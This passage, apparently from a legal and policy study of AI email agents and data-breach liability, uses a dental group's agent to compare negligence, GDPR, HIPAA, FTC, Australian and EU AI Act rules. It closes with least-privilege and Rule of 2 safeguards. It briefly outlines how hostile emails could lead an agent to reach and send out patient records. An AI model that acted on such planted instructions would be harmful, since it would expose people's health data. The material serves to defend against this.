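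For a practice in Ohio, the obvious candidate is HIPAA, the federal law that restricts disclosure of health information. HIPAA does not give patients the right to sue, and state courts differ on whether a patient can use it to support a negligence claim.

### Predicting the act and predicting the harm

The dental group could have predicted that an agent with access to too many systems might misuse patient data, even though nobody there could have predicted exactly what its agent would do with the forgotten billing login. In court, the group would describe the event in as much detail as possible to make it look unforeseeable, while the patients would describe it in general terms.

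Foreseeability can come up three times in an American negligence case. A judge may consider it when deciding whether there was a duty, and a jury considers it when deciding whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote. When assessing carelessness, most state courts do not require the defendant to have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

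The duty stage causes more difficulty. Courts in some states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider foreseeability at this stage. Others, such as New York's, consider whether the harm was foreseeable on the particular facts, which allows a judge to dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. Abungu imagines a hospital agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. Under the fact-specific approach, the developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated this exact scheduling error.

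Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they chose. They could build more transparent systems, such as decision trees, but they prefer complex neural networks because these perform better. They also choose to give an agent a goal and let it work out the steps. Abungu therefore wants judges to treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable at the duty stage. A developer could still persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care or that the particular harm was too remote.

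Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raised the most serious objection in 2008, writing about negligence generally. They argued that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries would be unreasonably burdensome. It would also be unlikely to lead to extra precautions, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that a broader duty might encourage developers to build more transparent systems.

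The hope for more transparent systems is optimistic, because a decision tree cannot read Ruth's email and compose an answer. The realistic alternative to an opaque agent is often no agent at all, so choosing the agent may be reasonable. But whether that choice was reasonable is a question of breach, which Abungu wants juries to decide. The objection therefore does little to weaken Abungu's narrower argument that judges should not dismiss these cases at the duty stage.

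The proposal would not directly help Ruth, because it covers only personal injury claims against developers. A version for deployers would have to cover different choices, such as letting an agent open every record and send emails unsupervised. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks existing law can handle agents if courts refine it. According to Abungu, Herbosch's view is that a developer or user can be liable if a reasonable person in that position would have foreseen the category of harm.

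On either view, the dental group would struggle to call a leak unforeseeable. Misdirected emails are an old problem, and the Spanish regulator has published a warning about agents configured just like the group's. A new method of attack would give the group a better defence, but only until the method became widely known.

### Whether the carelessness caused the loss

Ruth must also show that better care would probably have prevented her loss. If the group had no recipient check, but a thief took her record from the model provider's log, a check would have made no difference. And if criminals use her Social Security number after three companies have leaked it, she may be unable to show which leak they got it from.

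Herbosch compares the causation problems that AI creates to those in medical malpractice, where courts already decide cases without knowing for certain whether different treatment would have helped the patient.

American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose conduct left the claimant without evidence. Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a California case in which a father and son drowned in a pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. A patient could make a similar argument against a dental group that kept no record of what its agent did.

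The harm may also be too remote, even if the group's carelessness led to it. It has to be the same general kind of harm that the defendant should have foreseen, a requirement that American lawyers call proximate cause. Identity theft after a leak of Social Security numbers easily qualifies. A burglary is less clear if the agent emails a stranger the time of Ruth's sister's dentist appointment and the stranger then burgles the sister's empty house. The group should have foreseen that the email would reveal health information, but juries could reasonably disagree about whether it should have foreseen a burglary.

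### Damage and the economic loss rule

In *Warren*, the judge said that anxiety does not count as damage in negligence unless it amounts to a recognisable psychiatric illness. Ruth could therefore be mortified that a stranger had read her drug history and still have no claim. American courts vary in what they accept as injury. Georgia's Supreme Court found that the orthopaedic clinic's patients had alleged a recognisable injury. Law360's *Healthcare Analytics Co. Beats Data Breach Suit, For Good* reports that a federal judge in Michigan dismissed negligence claims based on an increase in spam calls.

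Identity theft can cause measurable losses, but the economic loss rule may prevent victims from recovering them in negligence. In its broad form, the rule bars claims for purely financial losses unless the claimant has also suffered physical injury or property damage. It is meant to stop one careless act from creating liability to an unlimited number of people.

In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court decided whether the economic loss rule applied by asking where the duty came from. A claimant can recover financial losses in negligence if the duty exists independently of a contract, but has to sue under the contract if the duty exists only because of it. UPMC's duty arose from collecting and storing its employees' data, so the rule did not bar their claim.

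The Oregon Court of Appeals reached the opposite result in a recent case about stolen health data. According to Mealey's *Oregon Appeals Panel Affirms Trial Court’s Dismissal Of Health Data Breach Case* (2026), the plaintiff alleged only economic losses and failed to show a special relationship or an independent statutory duty. Ruth's chance of winning could therefore depend on which state she lives in, even if the agent made the same mistake.

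Suing under a statute may be easier than proving negligence. In May 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled in *J.M. v. Illuminate Education* that people suing under the state's medical confidentiality law need not prove who viewed their records. They need only allege that the information faced "a significant risk of unauthorized access or use" (quoted in Mondaq). The court nonetheless did not let the suit, which a student had brought against an education contractor, go forward (California Courts, *No need to prove health info seen to sue over data breach*, 2026). One issue was whether such a company counts as a healthcare provider under the law (May, Nguyen and Agudelo, *Calif. Ruling Lowers Bar For Health Data Breach Claims*, 2026). A dental group would find it harder to dispute that it is a healthcare provider.

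### Standing to sue in federal court

Claimants in American federal courts must also have standing, which requires, among other things, a concrete injury, because Article III of the Constitution limits those courts to real disputes. State courts apply their own standing rules.

The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them had standing because TransUnion had sent their misleading reports to businesses, a harm that resembled defamation. The other 6,332 lacked standing to claim damages over the alerts because the alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the risk that TransUnion would send them out later was not enough.

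In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this test to a mistake that an AI agent could easily make. In *Black v. IEC Group*, an employee of a health plan administrator emailed a spreadsheet of insurance claims to one or more plan members. The employee had filtered it to show only the recipient's information, but the file also contained other people's data, according to the U.S. District Court's *Memorandum Decision and Order*. The breach affected more than 74,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *IEC Group Defeats Consumer Class Action Over 2022 Data Breach* (2025). The trial judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not alleged a concrete injury.

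The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing*, explain that the court compared the disclosure to a breach of confidence, a harm that courts have long recognised. The court also relied on the administrator's alleged promises to protect the information and on HIPAA's protection of health data. The plaintiffs did not need to show identity theft or financial loss.

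On this reasoning, Ruth would probably have standing if the agent emailed her treatment record to a stranger, even if the stranger did nothing with it. But the court did not decide whether the administrator had been careless, or whether unauthorised access is enough without evidence that anyone viewed, acquired or disclosed the data. Courts in other circuits have questioned some of the court's comparisons.

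Claimants who can show only a future risk are in a weaker position. In April 2026 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a claim by a user of Bitcoin Depot's cryptocurrency machines who alleged a significant risk of identity theft after a breach (Maatman, Bjork and Garippo, 2026, *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue*). A patient might also struggle to sue if her only complaint were that the agent had sent her data to the model provider. In *Popa v. PSP Group LLC*, the Ninth Circuit held that a website visitor lacked standing because she did not explain how the tracking of her activity had caused anything like the highly offensive intrusions and disclosures that courts traditionally remedied.

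Every member of a federal class action needs standing to recover damages. Since January 2026, members of a certified damages class in the Ninth Circuit have had to produce evidence of standing by the summary judgment stage, when a judge decides whether the case needs a trial, according to Blank Rome's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Class Member Standing in Healy v. Milliman*. If the dental group's agent sent out a file, the patients' lawyers would have to show whose records were in it. Of the 40,000 patients, those whose records never left the practice would probably recover nothing, even if they were worried.

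## What privacy and consumer protection laws require, compared

Patients whose records never left the practice may have no grounds to sue, but a regulator can still object to how the dental group protected those records. Privacy statutes also settle some points that negligence law leaves in doubt. Under the GDPR, for example, the group has a duty to protect its patients' data, so the dispute would be about whether its security was good enough.

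### Article 32 of the GDPR, factor by factor

Article 32 of the EU GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk. They must consider the state of the art and what the measures would cost. They must also take account of the processing itself (its nature, scope, context and purposes) and of how likely and severe the risks to people are. Its examples include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of whether the safeguards work. The UK GDPR uses the same wording.

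In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice divided this assessment into two stages. The controller first identifies the risks of a breach and their possible consequences for the people concerned. It then assesses whether its measures suit those risks, given the other factors. A dental group that started with its software budget and then looked for risks it could afford to reduce would reverse this order.

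Only risks to people count here, not risks to the business. For the dental agent, the likelihood of harm depends on the chance of hostile emails and of ordinary mix-ups between patients who share a name. The severity depends on which record is disclosed. The time of Ruth's check-up reveals little to a stranger, but a medication list can reveal HIV or a psychiatric illness. The group may therefore need stricter controls on medication lists than on the appointment diary.

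The GDPR does not define the state of the art. In practice, regulators look at which protections were available and recommended at the time. Guidance written for AI agents is very new, so the group has some room to argue that agent-specific safeguards were not yet state of the art. It has much less room to argue this about least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, because security agencies were recommending it long before email agents were sold. Article 24 also requires controllers to review and update their measures where necessary, so a configuration that was adequate at deployment may become inadequate within months.

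Because cost is a factor, the group may choose the cheaper of two measures that work equally well and leave out an expensive one that adds little. This resembles Learned Hand's formula in negligence, except that nobody has to put a price on the harm. Article 24, by contrast, does not mention cost.

The nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing count heavily against the dental group. It holds health data on 40,000 people, who can hardly see a dentist without disclosing their medical history. The group uses the agent mostly to arrange appointments, which seldom requires the full record.

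Article 25 requires controllers to consider the same factors at the design stage and to ensure that, by default, they process only the data necessary for each purpose. For the agent, that would mean a diary tool that returns only free slots unless somebody has a reason to show it more. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a voluntary process in which technology companies discuss AI products with the regulator before launch, so that it can try to influence such choices. The dental group would probably never take part, but its model provider might.

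Article 5(2) requires the controller to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's basic principles, including security. If the group chose its safeguards sensibly but kept no record of why, it may struggle to show that they were appropriate.

### What a breach proves, and whether fear is damage

In July 2019 the Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the tax agency's systems. The hackers had published data on more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might later misuse her data, or might blackmail, assault or kidnap her. She did not allege that anyone had already misused it. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

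The CJEU held that a breach does not by itself prove that the controller's measures were inappropriate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk, not eliminating it. Letting controllers demonstrate that their measures were appropriate would also make no sense if any breach automatically proved otherwise.

However, the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate. The Court reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if claimants had to prove that the security was inappropriate. This seems right in practice, since Ruth cannot inspect the dental group's agent, whereas the group can produce its settings and test results.

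A national court must examine the measures themselves, how the controller applied them and their effect in practice, rather than simply accept the controller's account of what it meant to do. If the group's policy is that the agent checks every recipient, a court would want to know whether the agent actually did. Expert evidence may help, but a court cannot insist on an expert's report in every case or treat one as conclusive. The Court accepted that a recent review by an independent public authority might make an expert unnecessary.

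Nor could the agency escape liability merely by blaming the hackers, a rule that the Court later applied to juris and its employee.

The Court went further on compensation than negligence law usually does. It held that fear of future misuse can count as damage, but the national court must check that the fear is well founded in the circumstances.

A ruling six weeks later showed when this limit can matter. Staff at the electronics retailer MediaMarktSaturn had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and recovered it within about half an hour. The Court of Justice said that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough to support a claim if the other person had never become aware of the data. Ruth's claim would be stronger because an email's recipient normally keeps a copy. But her claim for fear of misuse might still fail if the stranger could show they had deleted the email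 unread.

The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), though neither ruling binds English courts. A pension administrator had posted police officers' benefit statements to old addresses. The officers did not have to prove that anyone had opened the envelopes, but any fear of misuse had to be well founded. A patient in Manchester could therefore have a statutory claim for worry that would not support a negligence claim. Individual sums are likely to be small, but €100 for each of 40,000 patients would total €4 million.

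### How the UK regulator applied the test to Capita

Capita is a British outsourcing company that administers pensions, among other services. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), an attacker got into its network through a single device on 22 March 2023 and was using an administrator account with wide powers about four and a half hours later. By the end of the month they had stolen data about 6,656,037 people and tried to install ransomware on more than 1,000 machines. Some of the stolen data was special category data.

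The ICO found two main failures. Capita had not divided its administrator accounts into tiers, so an attacker who captured one powerful account could use it across much of the network. Capita was also slow to respond to alerts. Its systems raised a high-priority alert on the day of the break-in. Capita's target response time was one hour, but it took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. The ICO concluded that a response within four hours would probably have prevented the theft.

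The ICO then considered the Article 32 factors. On the state of the art, it relied on advice from Microsoft and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had recommended tiered accounts since at least 2018. On cost, it accepted that tiering a large network would be complex and possibly expensive, but expected more from Capita than from a smaller company with fewer resources. It also noted that Capita, which had often had only one security analyst on duty before the attack, more than doubled its number of analysts afterwards. The ICO did not consider the nature of the processing inherently high risk, but thought that the volume of data required strong security.

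The most damaging evidence came from Capita's own documents. Security tests had found problems with the administrator accounts in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023. Capita fixed one of these problems on the day the attack began and had still not fixed another. It argued that it could not analyse the test results together because its business units managed their tests separately, but its policy required every report to go to a central security office.

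The ICO also criticised Capita for never having tested the systems from which the data was stolen. That partly offsets any reason companies might otherwise see to test less and set themselves easier targets. If a trial shows that the agent sometimes opens the wrong patient's record, the dental group should fix the problem in every practice that uses the agent, or write down a good reason for not doing so.

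The ICO also reasoned that Capita could have introduced the foundations of account tiering before the attack, because it did so during its recovery. American courts generally do not let claimants use later improvements to prove negligence, although they may admit such evidence if the defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible.

The ICO fined the parent company as a controller and its pensions subsidiary as a processor. It calculated the fines as follows:

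| Step | Capita plc | Capita Pension Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum, based on group turnover | £96.9 million (4%) | £48.4 million (2%) |
| Starting point for seriousness | £38.7 million (40% of maximum) | £31.5 million (65% of maximum) |
| After aggravating and mitigating factors | £32.9 million | £25.2 million |
| After reduction for proportionality | £11.5 million | £8.8 million |
| After settlement | £8 million | £6 million |

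The subsidiary's higher percentage reflects the 5.7 million people whose data it handled for other organisations. The ICO made the largest reduction, 65%, at the proportionality step, partly because both fines arose from the same facts and would fall on the same corporate group, Capita had admitted liability, and its finances were a concern. The final total, £14 million, was about a quarter of the £58.1 million reached before that step, and a little over £2 for each person affected. The ICO found no evidence of significant actual harm.

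The ICO's May 2026 decision, *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc*, applies the same method to a smaller company. An attacker got in through a phishing email in September 2020, lay dormant for 20 months and then began moving through the network. The personal data of about 633,887 people ended up on the dark web. The company had not properly applied least privilege and was still using a version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2015. In December 2021, its outside security team was monitoring only 5% of its IT systems.

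The ICO set the penalty for these failures at 15% of the £17.5 million maximum, then cut it by 15% because of the company's size, which gave a starting point of £2.23 million. Reductions for cooperation and proportionality brought this to £1.61 million. The ICO then took off 40% because the company had settled before it issued even a provisional notice, leaving a fine of £963,900.

Both companies had left powerful accounts with too much access. Neither case involved AI, but an email agent that can open every patient record and write to any address poses a similar problem. The dental group would not face a fine on Capita's scale. Slaughter and May lists ICO fines for security failures in 2025 ranging from £14 million for Capita to £60,000 for the law firm DPP Law.

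### The American unfairness test

No general federal privacy statute would apply to a group practice in Ohio, but section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If the group promised patients that staff approved every email when they did not, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the promise as deceptive. The FTC would have to show that the group's security was unfair if the group had promised nothing.

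Under the definition of unfairness that Congress enacted in 1994, the FTC must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Patients cannot inspect or reconfigure a dental group's software, so the group could hardly argue that they should have protected themselves. If the FTC objected only to a missing recipient check, the relevant benefit would be whatever patients or competition gained from leaving out the check, not from faster replies in general.

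The leading case is *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told businesses which security measures the law required.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. It reasoned that the statute itself required companies to weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security, and that Wyndham should have realised a court might find its security inadequate, especially after the second attack. The court was ruling on Wyndham's motion to dismiss the case, so it did not decide whether the FTC's allegations were true. Wyndham later settled.

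*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) limits the orders the FTC can issue when it finds poor security. A billing manager at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed a file containing information on 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a reasonable security programme. The Eleventh Circuit assumed that LabMD's carelessness could be an unfair practice, but struck down the order because it did not say clearly enough what the company had to do, so a court could not enforce it.

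The two decisions are compatible because a general law can require reasonable security, but an order against one company must specify the changes required. If the FTC acted against the dental group, its order would probably list particular safeguards. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but violating an order can lead to a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. Patients cannot sue under section 5.

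### California's claims, audits and risk assessments

Under section 1798.150 of California's Civil Code, consumers can themselves sue a business if its failure to maintain reasonable security lets someone steal certain unencrypted data, or access and copy it, or causes the business to disclose it without authority. They can claim their actual losses or a fixed amount, currently between $107 and $799 per incident, whichever is greater. To claim the fixed amount, they must first give the business 30 days to cure the violation, if a cure is possible. Improving security after a breach does not count as a cure.

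This probably doesn't cover Ruth's case, because the statute exempts medical information covered by California's medical confidentiality law and patient data covered by HIPAA. The dental group's employees would have a better claim if the group was large enough to fall under the statute, for example with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. If the agent sent out a payroll file with 300 employees' Social Security numbers, the fixed damages could range from $32,100 to $239,700.

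Patients could instead sue under the medical confidentiality law, which lets each of them recover $1,000 for a negligent release of medical information without proving actual damage. For 40,000 patients that would be $40 million, far more than a British regulator would probably fine the group. The patients would still need to prove negligence and meet the risk test from *J.M. v. Illuminate Education*.

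California has also had rules on security audits and risk assessments since 1 January 2026. Businesses must be audited annually if they make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The same applies to businesses above the revenue threshold that process personal data about at least 250,000 consumers or households, or sensitive personal data about at least 50,000 consumers. The auditor must be independent but can be an employee. The first reports are due between April 2028 and April 2030, starting with the largest businesses.

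Risk assessments are required more widely. A business must complete one before it starts selling personal data, processing sensitive data (with some exceptions), or using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The assessment weighs the activity's benefits against its risks to privacy. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess ongoing activities that began before 2026.

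These rules would change little about how the dental group's email agent handled Ruth, because patient records are mostly exempt. They could affect an agent that screened job applicants. They would also affect a large online shop whose agent handled customers' health details, since handling such details would not by itself bring the shop under the medical exemption.

### Health data and the HIPAA Security Rule

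HIPAA covers dental practices that send insurance claims or similar transactions electronically. Its Security Rule requires them to protect electronic patient data against reasonably anticipated threats. The agent's vendor would normally have to follow the rule too, and would need a contract with the practice that says so.

Like Article 32, the rule lets an organisation choose its measures based on its size, technical capabilities, the cost, and the probability and seriousness of the risks. But it is more specific about some measures. For instance, every organisation must carry out an accurate and thorough risk analysis. Other measures, including encryption, are "addressable", meaning the organisation must adopt them if they are reasonable and appropriate. If they are not, it must document why and use an equivalent measure where that is reasonable.

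The law looks less demanding after a 2021 ruling in favour of the M.D. Anderson cancer centre in Texas. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had fined the centre $4.3 million after it lost a laptop and two USB drives, all unencrypted. The Fifth Circuit cancelled the fine, reasoning that the rule required a mechanism for encrypting data and the centre had one, even though some people had not used it. The European court's focus on how measures work in practice would make that defence much harder. If the dental group bought a recipient check but left it switched off in one practice, it might therefore have a stronger defence in Texas than under EU law.

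In January 2025 HHS proposed a stricter rule that would remove most of this flexibility. It would require encryption and multi-factor authentication with few exceptions, vulnerability scans at least every six months and a penetration test every year. HHS also expects organisations' risk analyses to cover any AI tools that handle patient data. Organisations would have 240 days to comply after a final rule appears. The proposal is not binding, so the existing Security Rule still sets the standard for the Ohio practice.

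HHS can impose fines of up to roughly $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same provision, and state attorneys general can also bring cases.

### When following a framework is a defence

Unlike the GDPR, Ohio law has since 2018 given businesses such as the dental group a complete defence to tort claims over a data breach if they had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. These frameworks include the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the ISO 27000 standards and, for organisations covered by HIPAA, its Security Rule. The business has to prove that it followed its programme. The law takes account of the business's size and resources and of how sensitive the data is.

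The group might not be able to use the defence for the kind of incident its AI agent is most likely to cause. Ohio's statute covers only breaches in which somebody obtains data without authority and thereby creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. If the agent emails Ruth's drug history to a stranger, she may be humiliated without being at risk of fraud.

A business can generally rely on an old version of a framework for only a year after the framework is revised. If the business wrote its programme before it bought its agent and nobody has updated the risk analysis, a judge could reasonably find that the programme does not cover the agent.

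Utah has a similar defence. Texas passed a narrower law in 2025 that protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages but leaves them liable for ordinary compensation. When the federal regulator HHS sets a HIPAA penalty, it must consider whether the organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. None of these laws prevents a claim under the GDPR.

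### "Reasonable steps" in Australia

Australian Privacy Principle 11.1 requires organisations to take "such steps as are reasonable in the circumstances" to protect personal information. The Federal Court of Australia was the first court to interpret this requirement, in *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (2025), which was also the first case in which the privacy regulator sought a civil penalty.

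Australian Clinical Labs, a large pathology company, bought the assets of a smaller one, Medlab, in December 2021. It missed certain weaknesses in Medlab's computer systems before the purchase. Medlab's files were not encrypted, its server ran an unsupported version of Windows, and its firewall logs went back only an hour. Australian Clinical Labs planned to integrate the systems by the end of June 2022, but attackers got in by 25 February. They took 86 gigabytes of data, including health information, and published it on the dark web. The breach affected more than 223,000 people.

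The Federal Court of Australia held that the test is objective, so the company's belief that it had done enough was not decisive. What is reasonable depends on the organisation. Hogan Lovells' *Landmark civil penalty of AU$5.8 million issued under Australia's Privacy Act* notes that the court considered the company's size, and A&O Shearman's *Privacy Act wakeup call* (2025) says the steps must also evolve with known threats. The court counted it against the company that it had relied heavily on an outside security firm, which told it after a limited investigation that the attack had not harmed anyone.

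The court approved a penalty of A$5.8 million that the parties had agreed on. Of this, A$4.2 million, or about A$19 per person, was for the poor security, and the rest was for failing to assess and report the breach properly. The court treated the interference with each person's privacy as a separate contravention. Gadens' *Federal Court confirms $5.8m penalty against Australian Clinical Labs over data breach* puts the maximum at the time at A$2.2 million per contravention, which would give a theoretical limit of about A$490 billion, too large to indicate what a court would actually impose.

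The maximum penalty for a serious interference by a company is now the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained, and 30% of its adjusted turnover for the period of the breach. The regulator has continued to apply the principle to larger companies. In June 2026 it published a finding that the telecoms company Optus had breached the principle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner published determination against Optus over failure to protect personal information*.

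The Medlab purchase is a warning for dental groups, which often grow by buying other practices. If the group connected its agent to a newly bought practice's records on the first day, it could be relying on systems it had not checked. It would be safer to wait until somebody had examined those systems, even if the practice's receptionists had to answer emails themselves for a few months. Australia's usual exemption for small businesses does not cover private health providers, so it would not help.

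### When the EU AI Act binds a deployer

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems rather than personal data, and it adds less to the dental group's duties than its name might suggest. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, but that they meet its definition of an AI system. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

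A system's use largely determines whether it is high-risk. Nannini and colleagues place an agent that screens job applications in the high-risk category. An ordinary customer service agent is usually outside that category but is still subject to the Act's transparency rules and the GDPR. If the dental group used one product for both jobs, it could have extra duties for recruitment but almost none for patient emails.

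The group's instruction to pass anything urgent to a dentist makes its position less certain, because the high-risk list includes systems that sort patients for emergency care. An agent that only forwards emails containing the word "bleeding" seems quite different from those systems, but one that decides which patients need to be seen first is closer to them. If the agent told Ruth whether to stop taking her blood thinners, it might also count as medical device software, which can be high-risk under a separate rule.

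Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in June the EU's member states gave final approval to amendments that delay them. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

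The Act's bans on certain practices have applied to deployers since February 2025. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The vendor would normally be responsible for that notice, but the dental group would be responsible if it had built the agent itself.

The Act would cover a practice in Dublin but not one in Manchester with only British patients. Ruth would not be a deployer if she used an agent for purely personal purposes. Even where the Act applies, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it does not adequately address the privacy problems of agents that carry personal data between different parts of someone's life. The GDPR will remain the more important law for the dental group's everyday use of patient data.

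### The laws side by side

The table gives the general rule under each law and omits many exceptions. The maximum penalties are those a regulator or court can impose, separately from compensation.

| Law | Standard | Who is bound | Who must prove what | Private claims | Maximum penalty | Effect of following a recognised framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK GDPR | "Appropriate" measures | Controllers and processors | Controller proves its security was appropriate; claimant proves damage | Yes, including for well-founded fear | €20 million or £17.5 million, or 4% of worldwide turnover if higher; lower limits for Article 32 alone | Approved codes and certificates count as evidence |
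| FTC Act, section 5 | No "unfair" or "deceptive" practices | Most for-profit businesses | FTC proves the practice was unfair or deceptive | No | Usually none for a first violation; over $50,000 per violation of an order | Useful evidence, but no defence |
| California, section 1798.150 | "Reasonable" security | Larger businesses; most patient records exempt | Consumer proves that poor security led to the theft or disclosure | Yes: $107 to $799, or actual loss if higher | Separate state fines of up to $7,988 per intentional violation | No automatic defence |
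| HIPAA Security Rule | "Reasonable and appropriate" safeguards | Most health providers, insurers and their contractors | HHS proves the violation | No | Roughly $2 million a year for repeated violations of one provision | HHS must consider 12 months of recognised practices |
| Australian Privacy Principle 11.1 | "Reasonable" steps | Larger organisations and private health providers | Regulator proves the breach in penalty cases | Complaint to the regulator, which can order compensation | A$50 million, three times the benefit or 30% of adjusted turnover, whichever is greatest | Useful evidence, but no defence |
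| EU AI Act | Specific duties, mostly for high-risk systems | Providers and professional deployers | Authority proves the breach | No compensation claim under the Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches by deployers, whichever is higher; a lower cap for small firms | Official standards help providers of high-risk systems show compliance |

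## Limiting what an agent can see, remember and do

The UK fines against Capita and South Staffordshire Water partly concerned accounts with too much access. An AI agent can make this weakness worse because it may read material from strangers and act on it within seconds. The most dependable protection is to keep data and actions out of its reach. If the dental agent cannot access the billing system, an attacker who gets it to try can do much less harm.

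The AEPD treats least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs) as the basic principle for managing an agent's identity and permissions. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll clerk, because the agent's task can change with each email.

### Access for one task at a time

The dental group should give the agent its own account, which the group can restrict or close without locking out its staff. Giving the agent a receptionist's login would be easiest, but it could then open everything she can, and the logs would not show which of them had done what. An agent that controls a user's screen raises the same problem without needing a login, since it can see and do whatever the user can.

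A separate account achieves little if it opens all 40,000 patient records. The AEPD recommends limiting how long an agent's credentials last and letting any extra permissions expire. When Ruth emails the dental group, an ordinary program could look for her address in the patient records and issue the agent a token, a kind of digital key, that opens only her appointments and expires after ten minutes. If the address isn't there, the program would issue no token, and the agent could give only general information.

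With 200 emails a day and a ten-minute token for each, about 1.4 tokens would be valid at any moment on average (2,000 minutes of access over a 1,440-minute day), and more on a busy morning. A thief who copied every valid token would reach the appointments of a few patients at most. But the program that issues the tokens can open any patient's appointments, so the group must isolate it from both the agent and the internet.

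Senders can also forge an address. The group could send replies only to the address on file, which would stop a forger from receiving Ruth's details but not from cancelling her extraction.

The group also needs an approved list of tools and destinations. The AEPD suggests a catalogue that records each service's version and reliability and covers both internal databases and outside websites. The list also prevents calls to services that the language model has invented. Each tool should accept as little data as possible. If the diary tool takes only a date and a free slot, the agent cannot paste Ruth's medical history into it.

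Approved destinations need to be specific. If the group approves a whole file-sharing site, it also approves every account on that site, including any that an attacker opens.

An organisation with several agents has to stop them from using each other's access. Otherwise the email agent could use a billing agent to get data it cannot open itself. The AEPD advises against passing permissions between agents except in workflows the organisation has authorised in advance. It also warns that agents create large numbers of technical accounts, which are difficult to monitor and revoke. A small dental group might therefore be safer with one tightly restricted agent than with ten specialised ones that nobody monitors.

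### Data that might be useful later

Two principles in the GDPR require something similar to the security practice of least privilege, even when there is no attacker. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.

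The way an organisation defines an agent's purpose largely determines which personal data seems necessary. If the dental group says that its agent's purpose is "running the practice", almost any record will seem necessary, but very few will if the purpose is to move appointments at patients' request. The ICO warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do.

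The ICO's report also says that organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". They need a justifiable reason. The report is not formal guidance, but the minimisation principle is binding, and the report's position seems a straightforward reading of that principle. The group could not let the agent open X-rays merely because a patient might ask about them, but it could reconsider if patients often did.

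Minimisation also applies to each step within a task. In an example from the AEPD, an agent that replies to emails does not need the recipient's name to check a draft's grammar, and does not need to analyse the content when it uses the name to send the message. The dental group could similarly replace Ruth's name with a code before her email goes to the model provider, and restore the name in the reply.

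An agent can sometimes infer data that has been withheld from it. For example, it might infer that a patient is pregnant from a diary entry about postponing her X-rays for several months. The ICO expects organisations to assess whether their agents could infer special category data, even if the task does not require them to. If an agent could, the organisation needs either a lawful basis and one of the exceptions for such data, or technical measures to restrict the inference.

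### The Rule of 2

The AEPD has adopted the Rule of 2 as a minimum that deployers should always meet. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of the following: untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the power to act. An outsider who wants to steal records through an agent generally needs all three to deliver the instruction, reach the records and get them out. The rule began in 2021 for browser software, and several authors, including some at Meta, later adapted it to agents.

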